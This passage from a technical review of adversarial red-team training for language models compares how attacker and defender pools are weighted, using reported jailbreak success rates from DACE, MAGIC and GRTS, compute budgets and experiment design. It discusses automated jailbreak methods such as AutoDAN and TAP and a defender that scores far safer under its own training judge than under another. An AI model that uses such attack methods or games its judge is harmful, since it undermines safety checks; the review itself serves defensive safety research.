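The variance rises while the gap in strength between newer and older members grows, and falls once the pools fill up with equally strong members. A developer could also make the opposite mistake, because repeatedly adding complete sets of copies to the invented table of three styles would leave the variance unchanged even though most of the variation comes from the cyclic part.

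The variance curve is compatible with a spinning top but is weak evidence for one, and the ordered heatmaps are evidence against strong cycles within this pool. Subtracting the row and column averages from the payoff table at each iteration would give a better test. If the spinning-top account is right, the remainder should grow in the middle of training and shrink later, as should the gap between the two sides of the saddle-point formula.

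### DACE's heatmap and its sampling error

Yu and colleagues report an even more orderly table for DACE. ASR rises with the attacker's training round against every defender and falls with the defender's round for every attacker. It is between 1.56% and 3.44% when the attacker and defender come from the same round, and never above 1.88% when the attacker comes from an earlier round than the defender. The newest attacker and the newest defender therefore form a saddle point, so Nash weights would be the same as latest-only weights.

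These percentages are consistent with 320 requests per cell, the size of the HarmBench set that Yu and colleagues use elsewhere. If so, 1.56% is 5 successes, 1.88% is 6 and 3.44% is 11. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 3.6% for 5 successes and 1.7% to 6.1% for 11. These intervals overlap widely, so the same-round results are not good evidence that either side was gaining an advantage.

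Neighbouring cells are even harder to tell apart. If an older attacker's true ASR were 1% and a newer one's 1.5%, independent tests of 320 requests would put them in the wrong order 23% of the time. If many neighbouring cells were this close, some exceptions to the order would be likely, but the table has none. This could be because every cell probably uses the same requests, which would make the errors in neighbouring cells similar. The overall trend from early to late rounds is very unlikely to be noise, but the table isn't enough to reliably rank one round above the next.

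### When the newest attacker is the weakest

Wen and colleagues made a similar heatmap for MAGIC with 320 HarmBench requests. They describe an attacker that improves early, then struggles to find better attacks as the defender adapts, until the game settles into an equilibrium. But a low ASR late in training can mean that the defender has become strong or that the attacker has become weak. Testing the attacker on defenders it did not train against helps distinguish these explanations.

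Yu and colleagues ran this test for both MAGIC and DACE, using 600 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The four outside defenders were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Attacker | Mean ASR, four outside defenders | ASR, MAGIC's defender | ASR, DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
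| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

MAGIC's attacker got worse against all four outside defenders between steps 150 and 300. Its ASR fell from 58.3% to 11.5% on Mistral and from 29.5% to 6.7% on Gemini. By step 300 it was the weakest attacker in the test against every defender, including the two trained ones. A weaker attacker therefore at least partly explains the low ASR late in MAGIC's training. The drop is much too large to be sampling error, but it comes from a single training run, and another run might not decline the same way.

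The step-150 attacker does better than the step-300 attacker against every defender, so this decline isn't a cycle and the two can be ranked, though not by age. Latest-only training would use the worst attacker available. Nash weights would drop it, but a much simpler rule that compared the two attackers' success rates and kept the better one would also drop it.

The table's equilibrium is also strange. Every attacker has its lowest ASR against DACE's defender, and the untrained attacker does best against that defender, with an ASR of 10.3% compared with 5.3% for DACE's step-300 attacker. That gap is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't noise. A solver would therefore put all the weight on the untrained attacker and none on the step-300 attacker, even though the step-300 attacker succeeds about twice as often against the outside defenders.

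A likely reason is that DACE's defender has learned to resist the kinds of attack used in its training and was trained less on plainer ones. Yu and colleagues take the low ASR as evidence of a strong defender, which also seems right. However, all the attackers ran with MAGIC's prompt template, so DACE's attacker lacked the grid of categories and styles it had trained with.

The weights are also very sensitive to the choice of defenders. Removing DACE's defender would raise the weight of DACE's step-300 attacker from zero to 100%. Every attacker would then have its lowest ASR against MAGIC's defender, and the step-300 attacker does best against that defender. It would also get all the weight in a table with only the four outside defenders.

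Yu and colleagues also ran the attackers inside four automated search methods against two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. DACE's attacker did better than the untrained one in all eight combinations of search method and model. It did better than MAGIC's in six, tied in one and lost the other by one success in 320. With the strongest search method, DACE's attacker had an ASR of 15.0% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.9% on GPT-5.5. An input filter in front of GPT-5.5 blocked some prompts, so ASRs on the two models aren't comparable.

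MAGIC's attacker beat the untrained one in seven of the eight combinations, even though its step-300 version did poorly in the earlier test. The search may have made up for a weak attacker, or the two tests may have used different versions of the attacker.

### A possible cycle between attack methods and defences

Checkpoints from a training run tend to resemble each other, so a more varied set of attacks and defences should be a better place to look for cycles. Yu and colleagues tested six attack methods, including plain requests, against several defences. Two of the defences, Self-Eval and SmoothLLM, work without retraining the model. Self-Eval has the model check its own answers, and SmoothLLM combines the model's answers to several randomly altered copies of the prompt. The table gives part of the results for Qwen2.5-14B, with three attack methods that search automatically for a successful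 prompt.

| Attack method | ASR, Self-Eval | ASR, SmoothLLM | ASR, DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 91.6% | 45.3% | 22.8% |
| AutoDAN | 26.6% | 48.9% | 16.3% |
| TAP | 40.6% | 40.6% | 25.6% |

Without the DACE column, this table has a cycle. AutoDAN-Turbo is the best attack against Self-Eval, but SmoothLLM resists it better than Self-Eval does. AutoDAN is the best attack against SmoothLLM, but Self-Eval resists it better than SmoothLLM does. The Nash weights are 33% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 67% for AutoDAN, and they guarantee an ASR of 47.7%. AutoDAN-Turbo alone guarantees 45.3%, so mixing gains only 2.4 points.

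Even that gain may not be real, because it depends on AutoDAN's lead of 3.6 points against SmoothLLM, which is smaller than the difference's standard error of 3.9 points with 320 requests per cell. On the other two models that Yu and colleagues tested, AutoDAN-Turbo was the most successful method against both defences, so neither model had a cycle.

Adding DACE also removes the cycle from the solution. DACE has the lowest ASR against all six attack methods, so the defending side always chooses it. The solver then gives all the weight to TAP, but TAP's lead over AutoDAN-Turbo against DACE is again less than one standard error. Repeating the test could easily move all the weight to AutoDAN-Turbo, with almost no change in the guaranteed ASR.

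All three methods in the table search for a weakness in whichever defender they face. This probably makes the results more consistent across defenders, because a good search can do well against many of them. Saved attackers that get one attempt per request can't adapt to the defender, so they have more room to specialise.

### How a pool can hide its cycles

An ordered table is evidence only about the members in it. DACE and MAGIC keep training the same attacker, so each saved version inherits most of what the previous one learned. If the versions all rely on similar tricks, they will differ mainly in how well they use them, so one would expect a ranking. GRTS restarts every attacker, which leaves more room for variety, but all its attackers start from the same model and train with the same judge.

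The timing of checkpoints can also hide a cycle. In the invented example, latest-only training returns to style B and defender a every four moves. A developer who saved both sides after every fourth move would have several copies of the same pair, so every entry in the table would be the same.

A table that combines separate training runs would be a stronger test. Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag agents did much worse when they played agents from another run. Yu and colleagues trained DACE from three different random seeds, so they could test the attackers from each run against the defenders from the others. Adding attackers built on a different base model would widen the test further.

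Using the same judge for training and testing can make the differences between attackers in a table look smaller than they are. On 320 plain HarmBench requests, DACE's defender has an ASR of 0.9% when judged by Qwen3Guard, which it trained with, and 12.2% when judged by GPT-4o. The two judges give nearly the same ASR for the original model, 25.0% and 25.6%, so the gap appears only after training. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap for MAGIC and Self-RedTeam. If Qwen3Guard also scored DACE's heatmap, as seems likely, the heatmap may miss differences between attackers in the responses that Qwen3Guard passes but GPT-4o would flag. Scoring the same dialogues with a second judge would be an easy way to check.

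Replaying old attacks during training makes cycles harder to see in a more useful way, by helping to prevent the forgetting that causes them. Yu and colleagues compared runs trained with and without replay, testing each run's final defender against 4,000 attacks archived around each of three training steps in that run.

| Attacks archived around | ASR, trained with replay | ASR, trained without replay |
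|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 7.3% | 24.5% |
| Step 200 | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Step 300 | 8.1% | 12.8% |

These rates are higher than those in the heatmap because every archived attack had already succeeded at least once. Without replay, the oldest attacks succeed almost twice as often as the newest ones, the reverse of the order in DACE's heatmap. With replay, the differences are small enough to be noise. The results without replay show the forgetting that a cycle requires. Showing a full cycle would also take an earlier defender that resisted the old attacks better, and the test covers only the final one.

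A solver applied to DACE's heatmap would give the older attackers no weight, but they probably look so weak partly because the defender practiced against old attacks. If the developer followed those weights and also stopped replaying old attacks, the next defender could become vulnerable to the older attackers again. The solver could correct this only after someone had measured the new defender against them.

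## Solved weights against uniform sampling: benefit and cost

Testing whether solved weights produce a safer defender than uniform ones requires training with both and changing nothing else. None of GRTS, Self-RedTeam, MAGIC, AdvGame or DACE includes that experiment. Ma and colleagues compare GRTS with training against one fixed opponent, and Yu and colleagues switch DACE's replay and coverage bonus on and off, but neither group holds the pool constant and varies only the weights. The closest tests come from card games and simulated arenas. These games have exact rules and no judge to fool, so they can't show which weights would work better in red-team training, but they give some idea of how large the effect can be and what other effects can be confused with it.

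### Solver comparisons in card games

Lanctot and colleagues compared solvers on Leduc poker, a two-player game with six cards and two betting rounds. They used their parallel approximation of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of levels at once, each responding to the levels below it. This version has no payoff table, so each level adjusts its weights from the results of sampled games.

In Lanctot and colleagues' comparison, projected replicator dynamics produced the lowest exploitability, followed by regret matching and then Exp3, a form of multiplicative weights that learns only from the opponents it samples. They did not test purely uniform sampling, but all three solvers mixed some in. Exploitability was lowest with 40% uniform sampling, which guarantees each member of a pool of ten at least 4% of the weight. When they measured winnings against a fixed opponent instead, 10% worked best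 and the choice of solver made little difference. The value of a good solver therefore depends partly on whether the developer cares about the worst case or about particular opponents.

Lanctot and colleagues also compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play, a neural-network form of fictitious play and so a rough stand-in for uniform weights. The solver-based methods reduced exploitability faster at first, which they tentatively attribute to better weights. Later the solver-based methods levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play reached a lower final exploitability.

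A developer who can run only five or ten passes would care more about the early results. But the methods differ in more than their weights. Neural fictitious self-play trains a network to reproduce the average behaviour at every decision, while PSRO picks one saved policy at the start of a game and uses it throughout. Lanctot and colleagues think this difference explains the final gap, because accurate mixing late in a hand is particularly important in poker.

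Zhang and colleagues' Goofspiel test is a cleaner comparison because it ran the same loop with Nash weights and with uniform weights. Final exploitability was 16% lower with Nash weights. Global PSRO, which also changed how members join the pool, made a much larger gain.

### Pruning the pool instead of weighting it

In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that the pool's contents made a large difference when they tested a method that limits its size. Once the pool is full, each new strategy replaces an old one. To choose which to drop, the method solves a rough payoff table for its Nash weights, sets aside every strategy with positive weight, and solves the table again for the rest. It repeats this until no strategies are left, then drops the one with the lowest weight in the last group. This protects a strategy that has a poor average payoff but beats an otherwise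 dominant opponent.

For Leduc poker, they compared three methods that all include the same bonus for behaving differently from earlier strategies:

| Method | Strategies available for training | Training weights | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with the diversity bonus | All | Nash | Second lowest |
| Fictitious self-play | All | Equal | Clearly higher |
| Pruned pool | A limited number | Equal | Slightly lower than with Nash weights |

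The pruned-pool method can also adjust its weights during training, but Liu, Liu and colleagues left this step out for Leduc poker because it didn't help. Without it, the weights in their pseudocode stay equal.

Equal weights did worse than Nash weights over the full pool, but about as well once the pool was pruned. Much of the Nash advantage plausibly comes from ignoring old strategies that now add little to training. Pruning removes those strategies too, and equal weights still give every remaining strategy a share of the training.

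Despite this result, a solver is still needed because the pruning rule uses one. Dropping strategies at random made performance significantly worse, as did removing the size limit. A limit of about 30 worked well in these games, but Liu, Liu and colleagues warn that other games may need different values. They also used different parts of their method in different games after finding that some parts didn't help, which probably biases the comparison with existing methods in their method's favor. All the results come from five runs.

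Pruning attackers is riskier than pruning poker strategies because the defender may forget how to resist the removed attackers, as with DACE's deleted attacks. A developer can still save the removed attackers and test new defenders against them.

### Games where the pool gains nothing

Weighting a pool can help only if the choice of opponent matters. Lanctot and colleagues' arena experiments include some games where it does and some where it doesn't. The table gives the average combined reward of two agents from separate training runs, both when each had trained only alongside its own partner and when each had trained against a weighted pool.

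| Game | Trained with one partner | Trained with a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, first map | 20.0 | 26.6 |
| Laser tag, second map | 9.1 | 23.5 |
| Laser tag, third map | 5.7 | 15.9 |
| Collecting apples | 146.9 | 138.7 |
| Reaching a destination | 106.3 | 91.5 |

Training against a pool helped a great deal in laser tag, where an agent has to react to what the other player does. In the other two games, agents trained with a single partner did almost as well with strangers as with that partner, so there was little overfitting to correct. The pool-trained agents scored 6% lower at collecting apples and 14% lower at reaching a destination. These scores add the two players' rewards together, so they are weak evidence about the worst case, but they show that training against a pool can lower performance, in addition to the computation needed to build a payoff table.

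The pool also didn't have to be large. On the third laser-tag map, agents trained with three levels lost 24.6% of their reward when playing with unfamiliar agents, compared with 15.6% for five levels and 15.0% for ten. If red-team training levelled off as early, a developer could stop at five attackers and five defenders and measure 25 entries instead of the 100 needed for ten of each.

### Pricing the table for GRTS

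GRTS ran for 15 iterations and trained one attacker and one defender in each. Each training run used about 20,000 three-round dialogues, for a total of about 600,000. Each pool ended with 16 members, including the original model, so the final table had 256 entries. Ma and colleagues don't give the number of dialogues per entry.

By the Hoeffding bound, 500 dialogues per entry would keep errors to about 10 percentage points, and 1,850 would keep them to 5. The table shows the resources both options need, first counting every dialogue equally and then assuming that a training dialogue takes three times the resources of a table dialogue.

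| Dialogues per entry | Dialogues for the table | Share of total cost, equal prices | Share of total cost, training three times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 128,000 | 18% | 7% |
| 1,850 | 473,600 | 44% | 21% |

A table dialogue only requires the two models to write their messages and the judge to score the responses. A training dialogue also requires the PPO update. In GRTS, this update involves a critic (a second network that predicts the reward) and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The factor of three is an assumption, and the true ratio depends on the length of the messages, the size of the judge and how often training reuses each dialogue.

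Filling in the table also takes more dialogues with each pass, because a pass that starts with $n$ members on each side adds $2n+1$ entries. In GRTS the first pass adds three entries and the fifteenth adds 31. At 1,850 dialogues per entry, those 31 take 57,350 dialogues, more than the 40,000 used to train the two new models. At 500 per entry, measurement takes more dialogues than training only when a pass starts with at least 40 members on each side.

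The last 31 entries don't affect training. The loop uses them only to calculate the final mixture, so a developer who plans to ship a single defender could skip them and test that defender against the saved attackers instead. This reduces the table to 225 entries and cuts measurement by 12%.

Table dialogues are easy to run in parallel because no model changes while they run. They can still delay the project, since the next training runs can't start until the solver has the results. At three responses per dialogue, the larger table also requires 1.4 million judgements, which could cost more than the dialogues if the judge is a commercial model that charges for each call.

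Solving a table of 16 attackers and 16 defenders as a linear program takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, so the choice between Nash weights, regret matching and replicator dynamics has no practical effect on the budget.

Uniform sampling needs the same 600,000 training dialogues but no table. The table's budget could therefore go to further passes, each training one more attacker and one more defender.

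| Dialogues per entry | Extra passes, equal prices | Extra passes, training three times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,850 | 11.8 | 3.9 |

So at the larger table size, 15 passes with solved weights take about as much compute as 19 to 27 passes with uniform weights. Beating uniform sampling after 15 passes each would show that the solved weights were better, but not that they justified the extra compute.

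### Storing and switching models

Both solved and uniform weights require a stored pool. GRTS keeps this affordable by training with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, an adapter of dimension $r$ has

$$r\,(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$$

parameters. GRTS uses $r=128$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the adapter has 1.05 million parameters and the original matrix 16.8 million, so the adapter is one sixteenth of the size.

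If that ratio held for the whole 3-billion-parameter model, each adapter would take about 0.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The 30 models that GRTS trained would need about 11 gigabytes, plus space for the two starting models, compared with 180 gigabytes for 30 full copies. Disk space is therefore unlikely to determine the choice of method at this scale. Latest-only training needs even less space because each old model can be deleted once the new one is ready.

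Switching between saved models takes more planning. With eight GPUs and eight prompts on each, a GRTS batch would hold 64 dialogues. Under uniform sampling from 16 opponents, each opponent appears in four of them on average, so the system has to keep many adapters loaded or swap them constantly. Using one opponent for a whole batch avoids this, but then each update reflects only that opponent. Nash weights are often zero for most of the pool, and a solution that uses three opponents needs only three adapters in memory. This saving is small compared with the work of measuring the table.

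Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version avoids the payoff table, but each training process keeps its own copies of the other policies at its level and below. With two sides, the table is a small grid of numbers, while the policies are large models. The parallel version could still save time with language models, but it would use more storage.

### Getting weights without measuring a table

Training already produces scored dialogues against the saved opponents, and several methods use these to set the weights. Anytime PSRO, for example, adjusts the attacker weights while the new defender trains. Liu, Liu and colleagues give the rule as

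$$p_i=\frac{e^{\eta\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta\hat r_j}},$$

where $\hat r_i$ is attacker $i$'s average result over its last 1,000 games and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights react. This is close to minimax weighting with saved attackers in place of attack styles, except that old results eventually drop out of the average.

The 1,000-game average would react too slowly in a run the size of GRTS's. If 16 attackers share 20,000 dialogues equally, each gets 1,250, so the average would cover most of the run and include many results against a much weaker version of the defender. An average over the last 100 attempts would react faster, but its standard error would be 5 percentage points for an attacker that succeeds half the time. The problem gets worse as the pool grows, which is another reason Liu, Liu and colleagues limit its size.

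*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Efficient PSRO, which also learns the weights during training. It trains several new strategies in parallel and starts from the previous weights when the pool grows. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, Zhou and colleagues report exploitability similar to that of earlier PSRO methods with less than a tenth of the samples and less than a fiftieth of the running time. Parallel training accounts for part of the time saved.

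The tenfold saving in samples follows almost directly from the budget they chose. Each of 100 policies trained for 10,000 games, which makes 1 million. The payoff table had 10,000 entries at 1,000 games each, which makes 10 million. Removing the table therefore cuts the total from 11 million to 1 million, whatever happens to the weights. The same arithmetic gives a much smaller saving for GRTS:

| Setting | Training games or dialogues | Table games or dialogues | Reduction from removing the table |
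|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' poker tests | 1 million | 10 million | 11 times |
| GRTS, 500 per entry | 600,000 | 128,000 | 1.2 times |
| GRTS, 1,850 per entry | 600,000 | 473,600 | 1.8 times |

The poker results also show that learning the weights during training didn't noticeably hurt exploitability. Zhou and colleagues found the same in matrix games, including one built from 888 policies for the video game StarCraft II. There, Efficient PSRO reached lower exploitability than five earlier methods. In a game that rewards players for finding seven separate regions of a plane, the parallel version found the centres of all seven. A version without parallel training found none, although it explored more of the plane than most of the other methods. So parallel training may improve the pool as well as shorten the run.

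Liu, Liu and colleagues report smaller time savings for their pruned-pool method. Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as their method in Leduc poker and 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel. It took 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel, because a three-player payoff table has an entry for every combination of three strategies. The two-player figures are a better guide to red-team training, which has two sides.

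Their method builds its rough payoff table from training results, and a red-team developer could do the same. Suppose a pass starts with $n$ attackers and $n$ defenders and adds one of each. The new attacker has trained against the old defenders and the new defender against the old attackers, so their training dialogues provide estimates for $2n$ of the $2n+1$ missing entries. The remaining entry, for the new attacker against the new defender, has no results.

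These estimates are out of date because the new models kept improving during the training run that produced the data. If an attacker's ASR rises steadily from 20% to 60% during training, its average over the whole run is 40%. Averaging only the last tenth of the run gives 58%, much closer to the final 60%, but leaves only about 125 dialogues for each of 16 defenders. The developer would also need to set a minimum weight for each opponent to get results for all of them.

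A rough table may be accurate enough to identify a weak strategy, which is all Liu, Liu and colleagues need for pruning, but Nash weights need more accuracy. Liu, Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the final mixture is harder to calculate without a full table, though this matters less to a developer who will ship only one defender.

### Training both sides on the same dialogues

With two sides, joint-experience best response halves the number of training games but does not reduce the number needed to fill the payoff table. In ordinary PSRO, the new attacker and the new defender each learn from their own set of games. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek instead collect one set in which both sides use their current weights, and train both new strategies on it.

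The simplest version worked well in Kuhn poker, where the saved strategies visit almost every situation in the game. In Leduc poker, it stopped improving at a higher exploitability than PSRO. The shared games covered only some of the possible situations, so a new strategy couldn't learn the value of untried moves.

Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek tried two ways of adding unfamiliar moves. Random moves helped most at a rate of 10%, and above 40% the results were worse than with the shared games alone. Moves from the strategy still in training worked much better, and worked best when they made up about half the play. This version came close to PSRO's exploitability with 1 million training games instead of 2 million. Adding separate training for each side in every tenth iteration closed the remaining gap with about 1.1 million games.

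The version that included moves from the strategy being trained also did about as well as PSRO in three simulated games with continuous movement. All these results come from three random seeds.

Their convergence theorem gives little support to the best-performing version. If payoffs span a range $R$, a share $\delta$ of the play comes from exploration, and each new strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response, the loop ends within

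$$\varepsilon+2R\delta$$

of a Nash equilibrium. ASR runs from 0 to 1, so $R=1$. With $\delta=0.5$, the bound is at least 100 percentage points and rules nothing out. Even with $\delta=0.1$, it allows an error of 20 points before counting any failure to find the best response. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

For language models, training the attacker would be the hard part. If it learns only from attacks that older attackers wrote, it may get better at choosing among known tricks without finding new ones. Letting the attacker in training write half the attacks would help, but it would also bring the method closer to ordinary training. Self-RedTeam avoids the problem by updating both roles from the same fresh dialogues.

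The table below shows how the approaches would change the GRTS budget if each entry used 1,850 dialogues and each method worked as well on language models as it did in games.

| Approach | Training dialogues | Table dialogues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved weights with a measured table | 600,000 | 473,600 | 1,073,600 |
| Solved weights, both sides trained on shared dialogues | 300,000 | 473,600 | 773,600 |
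| Weights learned during training | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 |
| Uniform sampling | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 |
| Latest-only training | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 |

Sharing dialogues would also halve the training compute for uniform sampling, so it gives solved weights no particular advantage. Learning the weights during training changes the comparison, because it takes about as much compute as uniform sampling. A developer who wants to test adaptive weights could start with that method.

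### What a fair test would need

A useful experiment would compare uniform weights, Nash weights and latest-only training in the same loop, with the same starting models, judge, training algorithm, number of dialogues per run, and rule for adding and removing pool members. Liu, Liu and colleagues' pruning result shows why the pool rule should be the same. If only one version prunes its pool, the experiment can't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of the weights.

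Small implementation choices need the same care. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that resetting the optimizer at the start of each training run generally improved results, and that most public PSRO code doesn't do it. The optimizer is the part of the training software that turns rewards into parameter changes, and it keeps information from earlier updates. A researcher who reset it in one version but not in another could mistake the resulting difference in performance for an effect of the solver.

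The experiment should compare the versions twice, first after the same number of passes and then after the same total compute, including table measurement and judging. Any difference in the first comparison comes from the weights, and the second shows whether the solver was worth the extra compute. The uniform and latest-only runs would save their models after pass 15, then continue training with as much compute as the Nash run used on its table.

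The tests also need attackers from outside the pool. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek's evaluation of the continuous games is a good model. They trained three new opponents from different random starting points, gave each twice the usual training budget, and kept the strongest. For red-team training, the researcher would train new attackers against each final defender and report the ASR of the strongest. The researcher should pick that attacker using one set of harmful requests and measure its reported ASR on another, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high.

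At the usual GRTS budget, three new attackers would take 60,000 dialogues per defender, a tenth of what the original training took. Doubling the budget would raise this to a fifth. Some of the attackers should start from a different base model, and a second judge should score the responses. The researcher would also need to test the defender against the old attackers, to detect forgetting, and on harmless requests, to detect excessive refusals.

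The number of complete training runs is likely to be the main limitation. Thousands of test dialogues can measure one defender accurately, but they can't show how much the result would change with another random seed. Suppose the final ASR typically varies by 5 percentage points between runs of the same version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need roughly this many runs:

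| True difference in ASR | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 |
| 5 points | 16 |
| 2 points | 98 |

These figures use a normal approximation, which is slightly optimistic for the smallest samples. Even with that optimism, three seeds would probably miss all but a very large effect. Sixteen runs with Nash weights and sixteen with uniform weights would take 19.2 million training dialogues at the scale of GRTS, not counting any tables.

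A single-pass experiment would take much less compute. The researcher would build one pool of attackers and defenders, measure the table, and train new defenders on the same attackers with different weights. Training sixteen defenders with each of two sets of weights would take 640,000 dialogues, about as many as one full GRTS run. This would directly test whether the solved weights produce a better next defender, though it would miss any benefit that builds up over several passes.

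The researcher should repeat the experiment with several pools, because the result may depend on which attackers they contain. In a pool like DACE's, where the newest attacker is the strongest against every defender, Nash weights are the same as latest-only weights. The experiment would then compare the newest attacker with a uniform mixture and would not test more complicated solutions. With a pool that contains many handwritten copies of one style, it would instead measure how much duplicates hurt uniform sampling. Publishing the payoff tables and weights with the results would let readers see which case each pool represents.
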